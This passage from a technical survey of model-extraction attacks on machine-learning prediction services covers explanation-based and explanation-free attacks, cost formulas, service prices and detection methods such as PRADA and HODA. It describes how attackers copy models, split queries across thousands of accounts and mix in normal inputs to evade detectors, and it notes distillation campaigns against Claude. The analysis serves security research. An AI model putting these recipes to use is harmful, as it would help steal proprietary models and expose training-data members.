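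This experiment does not test the SHAP values themselves, because AUTOLYCUS reduces them to an order of importance and discards their signs and exact sizes. An attacker who solved for the weights of a logistic model, as above, would use those signs and sizes. Magara and colleagues also mention that the values might help an attacker choose the length of each step.

The bin edges clearly helped on Crop and for some models on Pendigits. If a feature has the value 84 and its bin runs from 80 to 90, the attack with the edges queries 79 and 91, both in new bins. The control attack, which lacks the edges, always moves by one unit, so it queries 83 and 85, which will usually get the same label as 84. One unit is a tiny step for a feature that ranges over hundreds, so part of the gain may come simply from taking longer steps.

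Edges have no such meaning for categorical features. If a program codes red, green and blue as 1, 2 and 3, an edge between 2 and 3 depends only on the order it numbered them in. The gains on Nursery and Mushroom were therefore small or erratic.

### Where the bin edges come from

LIME's default bin edges are the quartiles of each feature in the background data. LIME computes them before it queries the target, so they don't depend on the target's predictions. An attacker with similar data can therefore compute nearly the same edges without querying the service.

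Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 combinations where the edges had reliably helped. They gave the attacker a tenth of each data set, separate from the target's training data, and compared the edges the attacker computed from it with the service's edges. The attacker's edges were better by 0.71 points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. For logistic regression on Crop, the service's edges added 40.9 points and the attacker's added 41.9.

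The attacker needs very little data to estimate quartiles. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that estimates from 500 records were very close to the exact values, and AUTOLYCUS can work with rougher estimates. On Crop, edges computed from 17 records, one per class, added 40.7 points for logistic regression. On Pendigits, the service's edges added 18.6 points, while edges computed from ten records added 12.9 and those from twenty added 15.4.

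LIME can also use labels to place its bin edges, by fitting a small decision tree to each feature. The attacker can imitate this with the labels the target returned for the attacker's first few queries. In the seven combinations where these edges helped, the service's version scored between 2.7 points lower and 3.7 points higher than the attacker's, and neither was consistently better.

The service's edges had an advantage over the attacker's own when the attacker lacked data from most classes. When the attacker had data from only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges were better in all eight combinations tested, by 5.41 points on average. With 11 crops or 7 digits, the advantage was only 1.18 points. Even with the smaller sets of classes, the attacker's own edges added 20.4 points compared with using none. Missing classes hurt the attack mainly by leaving it without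 starting examples in large parts of the feature space. Restricting only the starting examples lowered agreement by 20.2 points, while restricting only the data for the edges lowered it by 1.3.

This reasoning applies to the default bin edges because they do not depend on the target model, which is unusual for part of an explanation. The service needs the target to compute a gradient, a counterfactual or a SHAP value, so the attacker's own data cannot replace those.

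### CUTPURSE, an attack without explanations

Having found the service's edges replaceable, Magara and colleagues built an attack that never requests an explanation. CUTPURSE starts from the same examples as AUTOLYCUS and computes its own bin edges before the first query. It then spends the budget in three phases:

1. Make new inputs by mixing or altering the starting examples. Among those that stay close to the examples, query the ones farthest from the inputs already in the pool.
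2. Pair starting examples that have different labels, and search for the decision boundary between them with eight halvings per pair.
3. Continue as AUTOLYCUS does, but change random features and step from the attacker's own edges.

Five configurations with the same budget show what each source of information was worth:

| Configuration | Explanation from the service | Choice of queries | Mean agreement |
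|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | Random features, no edges | 68.8% |
| Defended service | Ranking | Top features, no edges | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Ranking and edges | Top features, service's edges | 76.3% |
| Own edges | None | Random features, attacker's edges | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | None | All three phases | 80.1% |

The LIME explanations added 7.5 points over the blind attack. Edges from the attacker's own data added 8.0, so an attacker who has such data gains nothing on average from the explanations. If a service withholds the edges and returns only the ranking, AUTOLYCUS's agreement on the Crop logistic model falls from 80.4% to 39.5%. CUTPURSE reaches 91.6% on the same model, whatever the service withholds from its explanations.

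The average combines very different results across data sets. On the four with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.9 points. On Nursery and Mushroom, which have only categorical features, it was 2.5 points worse, and for nearest-neighbour classifiers on Nursery it reached 71.0%, compared with 81.5% for AUTOLYCUS.

The results also depend on the query budget. At 100 queries, CUTPURSE can fall behind both AUTOLYCUS and the version without edges, because it spends up to 15 queries on varied inputs and up to 40 on boundary searches, leaving as few as 45 for the third phase. At 1,000 queries, the first two phases take at most 95. In the examples Magara and colleagues report, CUTPURSE was ahead by the time the budget reached 250 queries. Breast Cancer seems to be an exception, since CUTPURSE was ahead for all five model families at only 100 queries. But the test set has just 85 records,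 so a single disagreement changes the result by more than a percentage point.

These figures compare agreement at fixed budgets and do not show how many queries either attack needs to reach a given level of agreement. They apply only to tabular data, attackers who know the target's model family, and services that return probabilities. CUTPURSE trains its surrogate on labels and uses the probabilities only to discard varied inputs on which the target's confidence is below 80%.

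CUTPURSE uses confidence scores only in its filter for uncertain inputs, which wastes most of what the service returns when the target is a logistic model. A softmax model of Crop has 136 parameters, so equation solving should copy it exactly with 136 queries, while CUTPURSE used 1,000 to reach 91.6% agreement. Attacks like CUTPURSE are more useful against services that return no scores, or against nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models whose scores do not give simple equations. A label-only version of CUTPURSE would lose only that filter, but Magara and colleagues did not test one.

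## How prices, limits and budget size decide which attack pays

Whether saving queries matters depends on the price of each query and how many the service allows. Equation solving would copy the Crop model with 136 queries, while CUTPURSE used 1,000, but at a tenth of a cent per query the difference is 86 cents.

### The break-even rule

The total cost of an attack is

C = F + Q · (p + c), with Q ≤ B

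Q is the number of queries, p the price of each answer, c the cost of obtaining each input, and B the query budget. F covers costs that do not depend on Q, such as programming the attack and training the surrogate. Random points and generated pictures cost almost nothing, but a real medical record can cost far more than the answer to it.

Suppose an answer with an explanation costs r times as much as a plain one. If inputs are free and fixed costs are equal, the explanation saves money only if it cuts the number of queries by a factor of more than r. In experiments by Milli and colleagues, gradients cut the number of queries a hundredfold on a small MNIST network and tenfold on VGG11 and ResNet-18. At r = 20, using gradients would therefore reduce the attacker's query bill to a fifth on the small network and double it on the larger two.

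Costly inputs favour explanations. The saving then only has to exceed

(r·p + c) / (p + c)

With r = 20, the threshold falls to 10.5 if an input costs as much as a plain answer, and to 2.7 if the input costs ten times as much.

The rule no longer holds when a query limit rules out the attack it favors. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries cannot run an attack that needs 10,000 plain answers, however cheap they are, and may have to buy explanations even when they are poor value. The limit also affects which attack works best among those that use the same kind of answer, because some, such as CUTPURSE and the Lowd-Meek line searches, outperform the others only when the query budget is large enough.

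### What services charge

When Amazon launched its machine-learning service, 1,000 predictions cost $0.10, according to TechRadar's *Amazon has an answer to IBM BlueMix Analytics*. For real-time predictions, Amazon also charged $0.001 per hour for every 10 MB of memory reserved for the model. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied a model of handwritten digits from this service in 70 seconds with 650 queries, which cost about $0.07 at $0.10 per 1,000. Amazon has since stopped accepting new users and replaced the service with SageMaker, according to an answer on its forum, AWS re:Post.

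Other providers charged more in 2016. Google set a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and BigML charged from $0.10 to $5, depending on the customer's subscription. Copying BigML's German Credit tree with 1,150 queries therefore cost between $0.12 and $5.75. At the highest price, leaving features blank would have lowered the cost of copying the much larger IRS Tax Patterns tree from $505 to $148.

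*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists prices of $0.30 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries for seven recognition and detection products from Microsoft, Google, Face++ and Clarifai. Clarifai's image classification cost $1.20. All seven products returned scores with the label at no extra charge, so r is 1 for scores, and an attacker who can get them has no financial reason to run a label-only attack.

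The table shows what attacks from the earlier sections would cost at Amazon's launch price and Clarifai's 2023 price. It also shows how long each attack would take if the attacker waited 0.1 seconds for each answer, roughly Amazon's delay in 2016, before sending the next query.

| Attack | Queries | At $0.10 per 1,000 | At $1.20 per 1,000 | Time, one query after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solving, digit model | 650 | $0.07 | $0.78 | 65 seconds |
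| Retraining on labels, same model | 65,000 | $6.50 | $78 | 1.8 hours |
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | $2,000 | $24,000 | 23 days |
| Exact recovery from labels, four layers of 16 units | 5.3 billion | $530,000 | $6.4 million | 17 years |

Withholding the digit model's confidence scores makes copying it a hundred times as expensive, but the total is still $6.50, which would hardly deter anyone. Price becomes an obstacle only for attacks that need millions of queries.

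Deep classifiers can also be cheap to copy. Zhao and colleagues attacked a Clarifai service that recognises explicit pictures. They first trained the surrogate on similar unlabelled pictures, so that it learned useful visual features without any queries. They then queried the service with the pictures on which the surrogate's predictions had the highest entropy. With 1,800 queries, costing $2.16, they reached 95.1% agreement, though part of that agreement would arise even without copying.

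### Counting the evaluations behind an explanation

The 2023 price list covers labels and scores but not explanations, so r has to be estimated from the computation involved. A gradient requires one backward pass through the network for each class score, and each backward pass takes one to two times as much computation as a prediction. A service that charged in proportion to computation would therefore set r at 2 to 3 for the gradient of one score, and at 11 to 21 for the gradients of all ten scores of a CIFAR-10 model. MEGEX needs the gradients of all classes, so its reported eightfold saving would not offset the higher price unless the attacker requested explanations for only some queries.

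LIME and SHAP can require much more computation. By default, the LIME software makes 5,000 altered copies of a tabular input and runs the target model on each, so an AUTOLYCUS attack with 1,000 LIME queries causes about 5 million evaluations. Exact SHAP values for ten features require the target's output for all 1,024 subsets of the features, averaged over the background data. With 100 background records, that makes 102,400 evaluations to answer one query.

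Published query counts leave these evaluations out. Oksuz and colleagues counted each LIME or SHAP answer as one query when they compared AUTOLYCUS with equation solving and path-finding, two attacks that need only one evaluation per query. That count reflects the cost to an attacker who pays per request but understates it for one who pays for computing time. At 5,000 evaluations per answer, LIME would have to reduce the number of queries by a factor of more than 5,000 to save the second attacker money.

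Some explanations take almost no computation to produce. For a logistic model, the service can compute SHAP values directly from the weights and the feature averages, without extra evaluations. Two answers with these values are also enough to reveal the model. A service that prices explanations by computation would therefore charge least for the explanations that help an attacker most.

An attacker can also build some explanations from plain answers, which limits what a service can charge for those explanations. Oksuz and colleagues point out in their survey that computing LIME requires only query access to the target. An attacker would not pay more for a LIME explanation than for the 5,000 scores used to compute it, and could also train a surrogate directly on those scores. Estimating a gradient for d features takes d + 1 scores, so a service with a 30-feature model cannot usefully charge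 more for a gradient than for 31 plain answers. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the ceiling is the price of 3,073 plain answers, far above what a service could plausibly charge.

### Delay and rate limits

An attack whose queries don't depend on earlier answers, such as equation solving, can send them all at once, and the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined accepted such batches. Line searches need about ten rounds because each halving depends on the last label, but searches along different features can run in parallel. Path-finding on a tree involves more waiting because it discovers new leaves only as it goes. BigML took about half a second per query, and copying its Steak Survey tree with 4,013 queries took 35 minutes.

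If each account is limited to L queries per day, an attack that needs Q queries takes Q / (L · A) days with A accounts. At 1,000 queries a day, one account can copy the digit model from scores in a day and from labels in 65 days. DFME would take 55 years with one account, or 20 days with 1,000 accounts. Rate limits therefore hardly affect attacks on small models, while larger attacks are limited by how many accounts the attacker can open and keep.

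A limit per account is a weak cap on an attacker's total queries, because a well-funded attacker can obtain thousands of accounts, as campaigns against language models show. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew over 16 million exchanges from its language model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes a later total of over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new defences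 had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90% to 99%. These figures do not indicate how many queries it would take to extract a classifier, because a language model answers with long texts and these companies wanted its abilities.

### Detection

A service can also look for customers whose queries form an unusual pattern. PRADA, a 2019 method, measures the distance from each new query to the same customer's closest earlier query. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but an attack that keeps altering the same few pictures produces many queries close together. VarDetect compresses the queries with a neural network and compares their distribution with that of normal inputs.

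HODA, a detection method by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, uses copies of the classifier saved at several points during training. For each query, it records the saved copy from which the predicted label no longer changes. Labels usually settle early for pictures like the training data and late for unrelated or artificial ones. HODA raises an alarm if the distribution of these settling points across a customer's queries differs too much from the normal one. The threshold is the largest difference found among 40,000 random sequences of normal pictures, so the service can set it without examples of attacks.

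Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated attackers and customers. For a CIFAR-10 target, the share of attackers detected was:

| Method | Queries observed | Altered seed pictures | Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 pictures | Knockoff Nets, TinyImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% |
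| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 73.8% | 100% |
| HODA, 11 saved copies | 50 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| HODA, 11 saved copies | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PRADA fails against Knockoff Nets because the attack's queries are ordinary photographs that don't resemble each other. On the CIFAR-100 target, PRADA detected none of the Knockoff attacks after 1,000 queries. It is also slow, at 0.47 seconds per query, and has to store nearly all of a customer's inputs. HODA stores only eleven counts per customer, but every query requires eleven predictions instead of one.

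All these attacks used 50,000 queries, so an alarm after 100 queries would stop them at 0.2% of their budget. Attacks on simple models can finish sooner, since extracting a logistic model takes 41 queries on average. With gradient explanations, ten queries were enough for a 95% accurate copy of a small MNIST network. An early alarm therefore gives an attacker a strong reason to use explanations, whatever they cost.

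HODA wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of the simulated customers in these tests. At that rate, a service with a million customers would wrongly flag about 200 of them. If one customer in 10,000 were an attacker, the service would have only 100 attackers. The real rate of false flags is probably higher, because the simulated customers sent pictures from the same collection as the training data, and paying customers are less predictable.

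Attackers can adapt by mixing in normal pictures. If these make up 90% of the queries, the attack needs ten times as many in total. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave an attacker 1,000 normal pictures and still detected most attacks by observing for longer, up to 4,000 queries. The exception was Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 with 90% normal pictures. But an attacker with a large collection of normal pictures doesn't need to hide other queries among them. In the MixMatch experiment of Jagielski and colleagues, 250 queries on normal pictures gave 88.8% agreement, more than Knockoff Nets reached with 50,000 unrelated pictures. HODA compares queries with normal data, so it would have little chance of detecting those 250.

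HODA also relies on the service being able to tell customers apart. An attacker who stops each account at 49 queries can spread 50,000 queries over about 1,020 accounts. A new account that costs a dollars and lasts for m queries adds a/m dollars to the cost of each query. If an account costs $1 and the service bans it after 100 queries, that is one cent per query, about eight times Clarifai's 2023 price for the answer itself. This extra cost, like the cost of inputs, is the same with or without an explanation. At r = 20, an explanation therefore has to cut the number of queries only threefold, instead of twentyfold, to be worth buying. Strict detection raises the cost of every attack, but it adds the least to attacks that need the fewest queries.

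### What the attacker's own data is worth

A thief who wants an accurate classifier can also collect data, pay people to label it and train a model without querying anyone. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that extraction often saves less than this comparison suggests. Extraction is worthwhile only if

Q · (p + c) < n · (l + c₀)

where n is the number of examples needed to train a model independently, l is the cost of labelling one, and c₀ is the cost of collecting it. Labelling the 60,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 at $0.04 each on Amazon SageMaker would cost $2,400, and collecting them from the internet is practically free. DFME, with 20 million queries, then pays only if an answer costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who holds 3,000 suitable pictures and queries nothing else could pay up to $0.80 per answer.

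Amazon's launch price of $0.0001 was just below the limit for DFME, but 2023 prices were 2.5 to 12.5 times above it. Even at the limit, the attack would be poor value, because DFME's best reported copy was 88.1% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the target.

Shafran and colleagues then tested how much of an attack's success comes from the attacker's data and how much from the choice of queries. They built targets that answer normally when an input resembles the training data and otherwise use a second model with unrelated decision boundaries. In a linear example, an attacker who knows that the boundary is a straight line through the origin can determine it from two points. If the service adds one false piece of boundary on each side of the region that matters, the attacker has five parameters to find and needs at least six points, because the attacker can't tell which pieces are false.

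Success against these targets depended on how much suitable data the attacker held. Suitable data also mattered more than the choice of queries when the target was unmodified. An attacker without suitable data would struggle to find it by chance. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling a CIFAR-10 picture, so 20 million random queries would include about two. They conclude that the target is mostly useful for labelling data the attacker already has, which saves the cost of labelling the data but not of collecting it.

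In later experiments, too, the choice of queries mattered less than the data. When Oliynyk and colleagues selected queries by uncertainty, agreement rose by at most 5 points. Magara and colleagues found that removing the starting examples for most classes lowered agreement by 20.2 points, while CUTPURSE's two additional query phases raised it by only 3.3.

The evidence that attackers need data like the target's own is weaker. Zhu and colleagues reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 ImageNet pictures, which would have cost $120 at Clarifai's 2023 price, a twentieth of the labelling bill. The pictures were not entirely unrelated, since ImageNet shows many of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, but anyone can download them. An attacker with no photographs can now use a diffusion model to generate substitutes for common objects. Neither source would help much with a private collection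 such as medical scans or loan applications.

Avoiding only the labelling costs can also save an attacker a lot of money. An answer from Clarifai cost $0.0012, about a thirty-third of the $0.04 cost of a label from SageMaker. Specialist labels, such as a radiologist's, cost far more than $0.04, but nothing in the price lists suggests that services charge proportionally more for answers in specialist fields.

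The argument does not apply to attackers who want a copy that agrees with the target rather than an accurate one. Shafran and colleagues leave these attackers out because exact extraction takes so many queries. Neural networks do require that many, but an attacker can extract a logistic model with a few dozen queries at random points and no real data. Human labels cannot replace the target's answers here, because they do not reproduce the mistakes that a spammer wants to find. The price of labelling is therefore irrelevant to a spammer, for whom the attack pays if it costs less than the profit from the messages that get through.

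### One extraction in place of many queries

Extraction can also save queries in another attack. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the target's training data, which could reveal, for example, that someone took part in a clinical trial. When the service returns only labels, the attacker estimates how far the record lies from the decision boundary. An established version of this test takes about 10,000 queries per record.

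In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) extract a surrogate first and run the tests on it, which takes no further queries to the target. If extraction takes Q queries and a direct test takes k per record, extracting first uses fewer queries when the attacker tests more than Q/k records. Their targets were networks with 128 hidden units, trained on records of places visited (Location), purchases (Purchase) and hospital stays (Texas). The attacker started with about a tenth as many records as the target's training set, altered them, and used the surrogate's uncertainty and errors to choose queries.

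| Data set | Queries | Label agreement | Membership test on surrogate | Membership test on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% correct | 88.7% correct |
| Location | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Purchase | 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% | 84.9% |
| Purchase | 1 million | 96.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Texas | 100,000 | 78.0% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| Texas | 1 million | 88.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

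Extraction and direct testing take the same number of queries at 10 records for Location and 100 for Purchase and Texas. Testing 10,000 purchase records directly would take 100 million queries, or $120,000 at Clarifai's price, compared with $1,200 for one extraction. On Texas the surrogate remained 4.4 points less accurate than direct testing, so an attacker interested in a few hospital patients would do better to query the target. The 85.0% on Purchase took a million queries according to Oksuz and colleagues' measurements, although they give the number as 100,000 in their discussion.

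It was easy to tell which records the targets in this study had been trained on, because they classified almost all of those records correctly but only 54% to 66% of new ones. A better-trained target would reveal less about its training data, whether the attacker tested it directly or through a copy. The saving in queries does not depend on this, because the attacker uses the same copy to test every record.

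### Matching the attack to the answer, the model and the budget

The attacks in the table gave the best results for each situation at ordinary prices. Those that use explanations are worth running only if they cut the number of queries by more than a factor of r or if a cap rules out the alternatives.

| Answer | Target | Budget | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Logistic or softmax regression | One query per parameter | Equation solving | 100% agreement; 41 queries on average for two classes, 260 for more |
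| Scores | Decision tree with distinguishable leaves | Thousands | Path-finding, with blank features if allowed | 100% agreement on German Credit after 1,150 |
| Scores | Network with one small hidden layer | Up to 5 queries per parameter | Numerical search for the parameters | 99.96% agreement |
| Scores in 64-bit precision | ReLU network with one hidden layer | About 12 queries per parameter | Exact recovery | 100% test agreement up to 50,000 parameters |
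| Scores | Deep image classifier, many suitable pictures | Hundreds | MixMatch | 88.8% agreement after 250 |
| Scores | Deep image classifier, no suitable pictures | 5,000 | Training on diffusion-generated pictures | 88.8% accuracy |
| Scores | Deep image classifier, public photographs | 100,000 | Surrogate training with temperature scaling | 94.4% accuracy |
| Labels | Linear, two classes | Too small for a line search per feature | Adaptive retraining | Over 99% agreement after 827 |
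| Labels | Linear, two classes | At least one line search per feature | Lowd-Meek line searches | Near-perfect agreement after about 2,050 |
| Labels | Softmax regression | 100 queries per parameter | Adaptive retraining | Over 99.9% agreement |
| Labels | Deep image classifier | 10,000 or more | Surrogate training with selected queries | 78.6% agreement after 10,000 |
| Labels | Small, deep ReLU network | Billions | Exact recovery | At least 98.48% agreement on random noise |
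| Gradients of all scores | Softmax regression | 1 | Solving for the weights | Complete copy |
| Gradients of all scores | Small image network | 10 to 100 | Training on scores and gradients | 95% accuracy on MNIST after 10 |
| Exact counterfactuals | Linear, two classes | 1, or one more than the number of features | Geometric reconstruction | Complete copy, by proof |
| Exact counterfactuals within a chosen box | Trees and forests | About 100 | Tree Reconstruction Attack | Complete copies of COMPAS forests after 74 to 148 |
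| Approximate counterfactuals | Small network, tabular data | Hundreds | Training with Counterfactual Clamping | 95% agreement on HELOC after 200 |
| SHAP values in log-odds | Logistic regression | 2 | Subtracting one answer from the other | Complete copy, by calculation |
| LIME, with scores | Other tabular models, continuous features | 250 to 1,000 | CUTPURSE, ignoring the explanations | 6.9 points more agreement than AUTOLYCUS |
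| LIME, with scores | Other tabular models, only categorical features | 1,000 | AUTOLYCUS | 2.5 points more agreement than CUTPURSE |
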